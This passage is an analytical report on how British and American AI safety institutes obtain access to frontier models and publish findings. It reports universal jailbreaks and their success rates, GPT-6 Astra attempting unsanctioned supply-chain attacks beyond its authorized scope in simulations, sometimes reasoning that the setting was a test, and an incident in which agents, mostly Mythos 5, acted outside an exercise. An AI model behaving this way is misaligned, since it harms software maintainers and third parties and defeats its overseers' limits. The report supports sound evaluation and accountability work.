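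This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the government has promised contracts to its partners, but it does not address the risk to testing. The conflict-of-interest clause covers only procurement, so it would not apply if the department withheld a finding to protect its relationship with a supplier. No term in the three memoranda separates the institute's judgments from the department's commercial goals. Because the memoranda are not binding, the developer can stop providing models, just as the government can buy from a rival.

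Anthropic's later work for the department shows why the procurement clause may not reassure everyone. The department housed Anthropic's tester, UK AISI, and also became Anthropic's customer. It selected the company to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with help for jobseekers. Anthropic says the project "builds on" the 2025 memorandum, which also covers its research with UK AISI. Anthropic may well have made the best offer, and a memorandum about exploring public services would naturally lead to a project of this kind.

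One argument for putting everything in one deal is that a developer hoping to sell to the government has an extra reason to cooperate with its testers, and ministers could use that to secure better access. But they would have to be willing to withhold business from a company that refused. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, taking part brings no advantage in bidding for contracts, so a company loses none by dropping out. The clause protects fair competition but removes a bargaining tool that the institute could have used.

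### The American agreements

The American agreements are more explicit about access. In August 2024 NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate MoUs with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under each, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release and would do joint research with the company. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* noted that the agreements went deeper than the voluntary safety commitments 16 companies had made to the Biden administration. It also noted that the American institute planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the agreements were not legally binding.

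NIST announced the agreements but did not publish them. The public therefore does not know what counted as a "major" model, how long before release a company had to provide one, or whether the institute could publish a finding over the company's objection.

In May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, NIST said it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships continued under "updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Neither statement specified which terms had changed.

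The renegotiation is evidence of political direction, since the government itself says that CAISI's agreements follow instructions from a cabinet secretary. It may have done little more than replace the old institute's priorities with the new one's, or it may also have changed who can publish what. Without both the old and new texts, outsiders cannot tell which happened or whether the companies asked for changes of their own.

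The May announcement has a little more detail than the one from 2024. The agreements cover targeted research as well as testing before and after release. NIST said that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced safeguards, but this does not establish whether the agreements require them to. NIST also said the agreements were flexible enough to respond to rapid advances in AI. That flexibility could allow testers to demand new kinds of access, or developers to narrow a test.

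In the announcement, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, stressed the importance of "independent, rigorous measurement science". The agreements may protect that independence well, for instance by letting CAISI publish without a company's consent. If so, publishing the relevant clause would do the government little harm and would ease much of the suspicion. Instead, officials later removed the announcement from a US government website.

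### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

The US now has a second arrangement for early access, in addition to CAISI's agreements. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave federal agencies 60 days to work with the developers of the most capable models to design a voluntary framework for those models. The agencies would also build a classified set of tests to measure models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, would use these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

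A developer that joins can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order forbids reading any of this as a mandatory license or permit.

"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still comply with the order. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, a May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The final figure is much closer to what they wanted. This fits two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test, since industry sought a change and the policy moved toward what it wanted. It does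 not show that the lobbying caused the change, because officials could have had their own worries about delaying American products. It also does not show that 90 days would have served the public better.

The order does not name CAISI and gives it only a minor place. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work. They must consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but the secretary has no other role. BGR notes that even this role was missing from the May draft. The order also subjects the government's access to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. It is the only one of these American documents with a published text, and it does not entitle testers to publish their results.

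It is open to dispute how voluntary the arrangement is. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the order voluntary in form but pointed to the classified tests and the review period that the government would manage. Ten days after the order, and three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's latest models. Anthropic suspended access for all customers because it could not easily comply in any other way, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defense think tank RUSI. The directive did not rest on the new framework, but it gave developers a reason to volunteer their models by showing that the government can restrict them by other means.

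The administration said on August 3 that it had finished the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Some developers were better informed. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and his company's coming models, and that the White House had invited Anthropic to a meeting about them.

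The following table sets out what the public knows about the American arrangements.

| Term | Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 (since renegotiated) | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Framework under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | **Never published** | **Never published** | **Withheld**; the order is public |
| Early access | Before and after release | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
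| Reduced safeguards | Undisclosed | Frequent in practice; any duty undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Information exchange | Joint research and feedback on safety | Information-sharing and targeted research | Government shares test results "as appropriate" |
| Joint publication | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Confidentiality | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Required; details undisclosed |
| Institute's right to publish | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
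| Exit | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Legal force | Not binding | Voluntary; any binding terms undisclosed | Voluntary |

The usual reasons for keeping test methods secret apply to the hacking tests, but not to the list of participating companies, the framework's legal basis or the rules on publishing results. In August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested this information and the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many federal records. It sued four agencies on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the records will lose their value within weeks because new models are already going through the review.

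More than 25 organizations from the left and the right also asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had previewed it with selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argued that this entrenches the largest companies. If the coalition is right, the framework gives the largest developers something close to what Stigler thought industries want from the state, an advantage over competitors. The choice of trusted partners matters because early access to a leading model could be very valuable commercially. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out in October that the government had published no criteria for choosing these partners and no definition of a covered model. It also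 objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

The lawsuit has produced little information. In September the White House's science office released 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages disclosed little beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy said it would continue the case. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the government has released the framework's text.

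## How institutes decide what to publish about named models

None of the published agreements specifies whether an institute may publish a finding that a partner developer would rather keep private. The institutes' own statements provide some evidence, and their publication record provides more.

### Publication rules and developers' right of review

In a February 2024 statement, the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) offered the public only "a select portion" of its results, within proprietary and security limits. AISI did not aim to designate any system as "safe", but it also did not promise to tell the public when it finds a system dangerous. It did not say who chooses which results to release or what makes a result proprietary.

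The statement also does not specify whether a developer can read, comment on or delay a draft. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explained that testers need enough time to report back to a developer before the model's release. The post does not specify whether developers also see the public version or can object to its wording.

The same post describes a practice that could make it harder to soften a report. Before staff receive the model, they draft, review and approve the report, including the methods, the scoring and the kinds of headline statements they expect to make. The institute does this to save time and improve quality, but it also creates a record of what staff planned to report. If the final report left out a planned headline statement, someone would have to explain why. Outsiders could use that record only if the institute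 published its drafts.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, that outside evaluators could publish freely about tests they ran on a released model (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). Results from pre-release testing fell under nondisclosure agreements or required OpenAI's approval. The company listed the British and American institutes among its evaluators but did not say whether these terms applied to them.

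OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included excerpts from its contracts with private assessors, who must submit publications to the company "for review and approval in writing". The contracts treat the outputs of any model version still unreleased on the proposed publication date as confidential. This seems to keep results from an early version confidential even after the company launches a later one. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, have published after such review. OpenAI describes its work with CAISI and UK AISI separately, so the institutes may have better terms.

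An institute bound by terms like these could repeat its tests on the released model and publish those results instead. This would work well for testing safeguards, which the institute could attack like any other customer, but less well for measuring dangerous knowledge, which the public version's safeguards can hide.

CAISI's terms are probably in its unpublished agreements. In September, the administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy over the group's lawsuit about the White House's separate framework, but it later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

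### From hidden names to single-model posts

UK AISI published its first technical results in May 2024 without naming the models. The tests covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities, as well as safeguards. The institute later said it had reported on four models, although Longterm Wiki's page *UK AI Safety Institute renamed to AI Security Institute* gives the number as five.

In November and December 2024, by contrast, the British and American institutes named the models they tested, publishing joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both companies were already partners of the American institute, so partnership does not in itself prevent an institute from naming a model.

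The two reports did not start a regular series. In *Updates on AISI's work*, the UK AI Security Institute's index of its posts, no title or summary named a partner's model again for eleven months, until 26 November 2025. That post covered three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

The AI Security Institute acknowledged in December 2025 that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* argued that the public now needed accessible information too. The Trends Report pooled results from more than 30 models tested over two years, without identifying which result belonged to which model.

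Posts on single models became more common in 2026. In spring, UK AISI published evaluations of the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Findings about a model's abilities can be both a warning to the public and good publicity for the developer. The institute called GPT-5.5 one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, which a company selling security software might want to quote. Its September post on GPT-6 Astra was less favorable, reporting that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

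### Safeguard results without company names

Much of what the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has told the public about how well safeguards work is in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which pools results across models. The institute's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer many kinds of requests it should refuse, and reported finding one in every system they tested. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

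Some safeguards had nonetheless improved. The report compares the safeguards of two leading models, released six months apart, against requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the older model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, and the model then complied with 98% of the harmful requests. Breaking the newer model's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new attack, which succeeded 89% of the time. The expert effort required had risen about fortyfold, and the institute expected a novice to need far longer.

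The improvement was uneven. For biological misuse, one company's recent model took 30 minutes to jailbreak and another's took more than ten times as long. Jailbreaking a single model could also take five hours for biological requests but only 10 minutes for requests of another kind. An open-weight model took 20 minutes.

More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. The institute compared models' scores on a standard science benchmark with how often attacks on them succeeded, using data from a public hacking competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company spends on them.

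That conclusion implies that weak safeguards are largely a company's choice, which makes the missing names more important. The report calls the companies "Provider A" to "Provider F" and states that it does not label specific models or companies. A reader cannot find out whose safeguards failed in 30 minutes, whether the company has since fixed them, or whether its own safety claims match the test results.

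Even the fortyfold improvement is hard to interpret without the models' names, because the report does not say whether the same company built both. If one company did, the result is good evidence that its safeguards improved. Otherwise, part of the gap may reflect a difference between the companies, since the report also finds a tenfold difference between two recent models from different providers.

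The report does name OpenAI and Anthropic when it describes safeguard techniques that preceded the improvements. This gives companies some public credit for progress, while no company is blamed for a weak result. The naming may well be innocent, since both companies had already published the techniques and the institute could hardly describe them without naming the companies.

Pooling results across models has an advantage over naming only some of them, which can mislead readers about how common flaws are. The finding that every tested system had a universal jailbreak avoids this problem because it covers strong and weak models alike. But the institute still chose which pooled results to include.

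### Models tested and models named

The following count uses the titles and summaries in UK AISI's index of posts as of 25 November 2026 and in NIST's list of CAISI publications as of early December. It excludes products mentioned only for comparison.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Total tested | More than 30 models by December 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Anthropic models named | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) |
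| OpenAI models named | o1, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra | o1 |
| Other American or British developers' models named | None | None |
| Chinese models named | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 | Several early DeepSeek models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |

By the end of 2025, UK AISI had named five of the more than 30 models it had tested in this way. It named seven more in the following eleven months. The share it now names is unclear because the total number of tested models dates from 2025.

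The true figure is probably higher, because a post can name models that its summary leaves out. For example, the institute tested seven language models on simulated cyberattacks in early 2026, and the summary names none of them.

No title or summary in the index names a Google model, although Google DeepMind is the only developer that promised UK AISI access in a published memorandum. Nine of the twelve models listed come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The index doesn't show why Google's models are absent. Google may have insisted on privacy, the institute may have had less to report, or the results may appear inside longer posts.

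CAISI counts evaluations instead of models, so the table does not give a share for it. In May 2026, ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) put the total at more than 40 evaluations. Four of the reports on NIST's list cover evaluations from before then. Some of the other evaluations tested unreleased models, and the public does not know which companies built them.

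Since December 2024, every model these entries name as the subject of an evaluation has been Chinese. American models appear in some of the reports for comparison. CAISI (2026), for instance, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with the best American models and put it about eight months behind. Readers therefore learn something about American models' capabilities, but much less about their flaws.

### Reasons to leave out a name

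The risk of helping attackers clearly justifies keeping a working jailbreak secret. It is a weaker reason to withhold the company's name, although attackers could use the name to decide which model to try first. The risk falls once the company fixes the flaw, and the institute could then publish the name and the severity of the problem without the method.

Institutes have not applied this reason consistently. CAISI named GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, in a public assessment of its safeguards. The case for discretion might seem especially strong for open-weight models, because a developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. But CAISI's staff could reasonably reply that attackers can easily strip the safeguards from such a model anyway, so a public report adds little to the danger.

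Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold information about a model before launch than after it. Before launch, a company may not want competitors to know that the model exists or when it will be released. UK AISI uses one code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-release test, and shares information only with staff who need it. After launch, the model's name is no longer secret, though some details of how its safeguards work may be.

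Avoiding unfair comparisons is a less obvious reason to withhold model names, and a good one for the pooled report. UK AISI sometimes tested versions whose safeguards differed from those on the public product, and it did not always build custom tools to draw out a model's full ability. A ranking based on unequal tests could disadvantage the company that gave testers the most access. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that comparisons between systems need the same tasks, scoring and budget. Methods also differ between institutes. According to the business publication Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that UK AISI and CAISI do not use standard tests.

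An institute can name a model without ranking it, as in the single-model posts of 2026. The institute can also report which version its testers had and for how long.

Neither institute says it withholds model names to keep its access to developers' models, but an institute with that motive could cite misuse or trade secrets instead. Their publications allow a rough check, because an institute afraid of losing access should be more willing to name models from Chinese companies, which have given it none, than models from its partners. CAISI's publications since 2024 fit this pattern, but they are poor evidence of industry pressure because CAISI's official duties include assessing foreign adversaries' systems. UK AISI's publications fit the pattern less well, since three-quarters of the models it has named come from two partners.

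Much of the harm from publishing results without naming the models falls on buyers. A hospital or bank choosing between two models may care a great deal whether an expert can defeat the safeguards in half an hour or only after most of a working day. The institute has measured that difference, but the buyer has to assume that the models are alike, trust the companies' own claims or pay for another test. Careful developers also lose, because a company gains fewer customers by paying for strong safeguards when nobody can see who has them.

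When an institute doesn't name the model it tested, outsiders also can't check whether the developer responded to a finding. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and other evaluators. It identified 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that could indicate a safety hazard. Of these, 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the company had publicly documented no specific and proportionate response that it attributed to the finding.

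Some of those companies may have fixed the flaw without saying so. Naming a model lets outsiders ask questions, but the study also suggests that it is not enough to make the developer explain itself. Legislators or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case led to binding action.

### Why a developer's system card is a weaker channel

Institutes' findings also reach the public through system cards, documents in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests. These cards usually appear when customers are deciding whether to use the model. They could also include details that an institute would have to leave out, because a company can disclose its own secrets without asking anyone's permission.

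OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had "the final say" over the content of its system cards. It publishes either agreed excerpts from an evaluator's report or its own summary, which it shares with the evaluator before release. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company says it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant". An evaluator can presumably object to an inaccurate summary, but it cannot make OpenAI include a finding that the company considers irrelevant.

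Omissions from a developer's model card are hard to interpret. If a card describes UK AISI's biological tests but doesn't mention cyber tests, the institute may not have run any, may have found nothing of interest, or may have found a serious problem. An institute's own report can also mislead by omission, but legislators can question its staff about what they chose to leave out. Legislators cannot easily question a company about why it shortened a government finding.

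*Frontier AI Auditing* found that system cards often leave out the methods readers need to judge a result. A statement that government testers found "limited" ability means little if they had the model for only two days or could not switch off its safeguards. The institute's name can also make other claims in the card seem more credible, even though its staff never examined them.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and found that developers ran 68% of them internally. The outside tests came from evaluators that several developers used, and some of these evaluators had funding from developers. An institute's findings are therefore a valuable addition to a system card, but readers get the full benefit only when the institute chooses how to word them.

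Developers sometimes report institutes' negative findings about their own models. In its 2026 playbook, OpenAI reported that UK AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across the malicious cyber requests the company supplied. The institute had already published its own evaluation of the model, so anyone could compare the two accounts, and OpenAI would have gained little by leaving the jailbreak out.

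## Have institutes contradicted the developers they work with?

Comparing a developer's claims with an institute's published findings is the most direct public check on whether the institute defers to its partners. In the cases below, a finding confirms a claim by supporting it, qualifies it by adding an important limit, and contradicts it by supporting the opposite answer to the same question. Contradictions are more informative than confirmations because an institute that feared losing access would try to avoid contradicting the developer. A confirmation does not prove deference, since the developer may be right.

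The best cases come from UK AISI in 2026. CAISI offers little to compare, because its recent public evaluations are all of Chinese models.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released it to members of Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity alliance that includes rival AI companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic estimated that it would be 6 to 18 months before another company released a model with similar hacking abilities.

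UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one kind, capture-the-flag tasks, a model must exploit weaknesses in a system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Those tasks test skills in isolation, so the institute also used a simulated attack on a corporate network, called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes,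 and the institute expected better results with a higher limit.

The institute acknowledged that the simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that Mythos Preview was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves the computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it can attack industrial ones.

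People who believed Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview and people who suspected marketing could both cite UK AISI's report. It called the model "a step up over previous frontier models", but noted in the same sentence that the whole field was already improving rapidly. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* treated the assessment as a balance between claims of hype and claims of a major shift. The report confirms that Mythos Preview was ahead of the other models UK AISI had tested, but it qualifies the alarm about the model by leaving open how much danger a well-run company faced.

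In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. This version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, identified it as the version that Glasswing members received. Some people had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 partly because they were relying on tests of the earlier, weaker version.

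The April report had therefore understated what Glasswing members could do with the model. The institute can test only the version that the developer supplies. In this case the weaker version made Anthropic's claims look less impressive than they should have, so the company probably did not supply it for that purpose. But a developer that wanted its model to seem less dangerous could benefit from supplying an early version.

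### GPT-5.5

UK AISI published its evaluation of GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. Axios reported that the model finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while the institute's May post gives 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 also did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. Axios pointed out that these results cast doubt on Anthropic's estimate that its lead would last at least six months.

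The institute also gave a reason to expect leads in hacking ability to be short. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute saw this ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working autonomously. If so, a rival could catch up with Mythos Preview without trying to copy it.

The stronger version of Mythos Preview restored part of Anthropic's lead, though the evidence from The Last Ones is weak. The gap between six successes in ten and three in ten could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). Cooling Tower is better evidence of a lead, since no other model had completed it. The institute's capture-the-flag tasks could no longer distinguish the two models, because both succeeded almost every time on the longest ones, which take human experts eight hours or more.

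Even against the stronger version, Anthropic's estimate was probably too long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, just under five months after the Mythos announcement, and Astra later beat a harder simulation than either of these. UK AISI has so far reported results on that simulation only for OpenAI's models, so a direct comparison is not possible. Its work therefore qualifies Anthropic's claim without refuting it. The institute did not need to confront Anthropic to do this, only to report fairly on a model from OpenAI, another of its partners.

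The institute's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards was less favorable to OpenAI, as it found a universal jailbreak. This weakens any assurance that the safeguards kept malicious users from exploiting the model's hacking abilities. But it is weak evidence that the institute will publicly challenge a partner, because OpenAI reported the jailbreak itself and had supplied the harmful requests for the test.

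### GPT-6 Astra

The clearest contradiction concerns GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, described the model as "better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor, and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

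UK AISI had tested Astra before its release on a narrower question, whether it would attack unrelated software during a hacking test, as AI agents had done over the summer. Such a supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute looked for this behavior safely. Other AI models simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available. The researchers counted how often the model being tested left the exercise to attack outside software projects.

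Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on fewer scenarios. The true rates may be higher, because some runs timed out at an earlier stage of an attack. But the institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters that would probably have blocked much of this behavior in the public product.

Souly and colleagues considered whether Astra attacked because it had noticed that the exercise was a simulation. Astra discussed this possibility more often than the earlier models did, and sometimes gave it as a justification. The researchers could not rule out that this explains part of the increase. However, Astra often attacked while unsure whether its target was real, and some of the errors it thought it had found in the simulation did not exist. The researchers also argued that leaving the permitted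 scope is a failure to follow instructions whether or not the target is real.

Clearer instructions made attacks much less common. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misbehavior, Astra carried out full attacks in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number fell to 4 of 49. An operator who writes careful instructions would therefore still face some risk, but much less than the 29% figure.

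OpenAI's claim and the institute's finding can both be accurate about their own tests. OpenAI simulated the kind of programming work its staff do every day, whereas UK AISI chose situations likely to lead a model outside its scope. Astra may well behave better than Sol in ordinary use. But OpenAI presented staying in scope as a general improvement, and the institute contradicted that by finding a setting in which Astra left its scope almost five times as often as Sol.

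UK AISI left readers to notice the conflict with OpenAI's claim that alignment had improved. The headline of its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) is blunt, and the technical report calls the behavior "concerning", but the report compares Astra only with earlier models and does not mention OpenAI's claim. A day later, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported both the attack rate and the doubts about simulation.

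The post appeared 25 days after Astra's release, too late for customers who adopted the model at launch. They could have found results from an early version of the test in OpenAI's system card, but the company's shorter safety overview omitted those results. The overview did include other bad news, such as a finding that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Outsiders noticed the gap between the company's account and the test results. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, written for the security company Socket, Gooding found something "unintentionally comical" in OpenAI's comparison of the two generations.

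OpenAI also softened its account before the institute published. According to the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests on 9 September, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This is close to the lesson of the institute's report, though OpenAI does not mention UK AISI in the log as a reason for the change.

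### What happened after the contradiction

Six weeks after the post, OpenAI gave UK AISI its next model before release. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested the model from 10 to 13 November with the cyber safeguards off. This is good evidence that an institute can publicly contradict OpenAI and keep its access, even to a version with reduced safeguards. The institute also took a risk by publishing the post four days after Politico reported that the White House wanted American developers to withhold new models from the British. However, one case cannot establish how other developers would react, or how OpenAI would react to a finding that drove away more customers.

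The November test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for attackers to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the simulation to remain unsolved for much longer.

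OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for hacking ability, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The institute said its results supported that rating, though a test on a single simulated network cannot establish what the models could do to many real ones. Confirming such a rating increases the pressure on a company to adopt strong safeguards, but it also helps the company by showing buyers of security software that the model is exceptionally capable.

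### The incident report on Mythos 5

UK AISI's August 2026 report on its cyber-testing incident is harder to classify as a contradiction. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and agents took unsanctioned actions outside it in 10 of those runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the totals are a poor guide to how often either model would take such actions again.

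The institute accepted part of the blame. It had left internet access open and had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise live. Some of the instructions also led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the task within its intended limits. The institute planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In its own account, OpenAI reported the same two actions by its model and noted that the institute had not told agents how they could use the internet.

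The report neither confirms nor contradicts a particular claim by either company, because it does not test one. It does show that UK AISI was willing to publish something embarrassing to two partners and to itself. The institute could hardly have kept the incident private, since it had to alert GitHub, where some of the actions took place, and others who were affected. But it chose to name the models, which it had not done when it published its pooled safeguard results.

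### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google did not publish a safety report when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. Fortune (2025) argued that this broke several promises, including one made at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models. On 29 August, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

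Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments. It said its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent rigorous safety checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". But it confirmed that it had not given UK AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. Both statements can be true if UK AISI tested the model afterwards, but a reader who saw only the statement about safety checks would probably assume that the testing came before release.

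The lawmakers' case is stronger on access than on reporting. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Google agreed that the institute would test new models before release, and that commitment is hard to reconcile with what happened to Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies pledged to report publicly on what their models can do, but the pledge did not require them to do so on launch day, so a late report might still satisfy it.

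UK AISI could have clarified the timing, because it would know when it received the model. Its index of posts has no entry on the dispute. This is only weak evidence of deference, since the institute or ministers may have responded in the press, in Parliament or in letters to the lawmakers. Google DeepMind gave the institute a written promise of priority access less than four months later, so they may have settled the matter privately.

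An institute's silence matters more here, where the company cited the institute's testing in its own defense, than when an institute leaves a model out of its publications. If an institute lets such a statement stand without saying when the test took place, it gives the company credibility that the test may not justify. The institute could give the date without revealing test results or trade secrets.

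### No published rebuke or advice against a release

The following table classes the cases in which a developer made a claim that an institute's work could test.

| Developer's claim | What UK AISI published | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no rival will match Mythos Preview's hacking abilities for 6 to 18 months | Mythos Preview led in early April; GPT-5.5 came close within weeks | Qualifying |
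| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying in scope | Astra left its scope more often in simulated hacking exercises | **Contradicting**, in that setting |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have "Critical" hacking ability | Both beat Zero Energy in every completed run | Confirming |
| Google DeepMind: UK AISI's safety checks covered Gemini 2.5 | No entry in its index of posts | Unresolved |

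The table covers a small set of results that UK AISI chose to publish, so any contradictions it suppressed would be missing. It can show that the institute sometimes contradicts a partner, but not how often it does so when it has reason to.

No title in the AI Security Institute's index up to 26 October 2026 rebukes a partner developer or advises against a release. Its reports on Mythos Preview, the Mythos 5 incident and GPT-6 Astra do neither. The strongest advice in the Astra report, that defenses such as monitoring are increasingly critical, applies to every developer.

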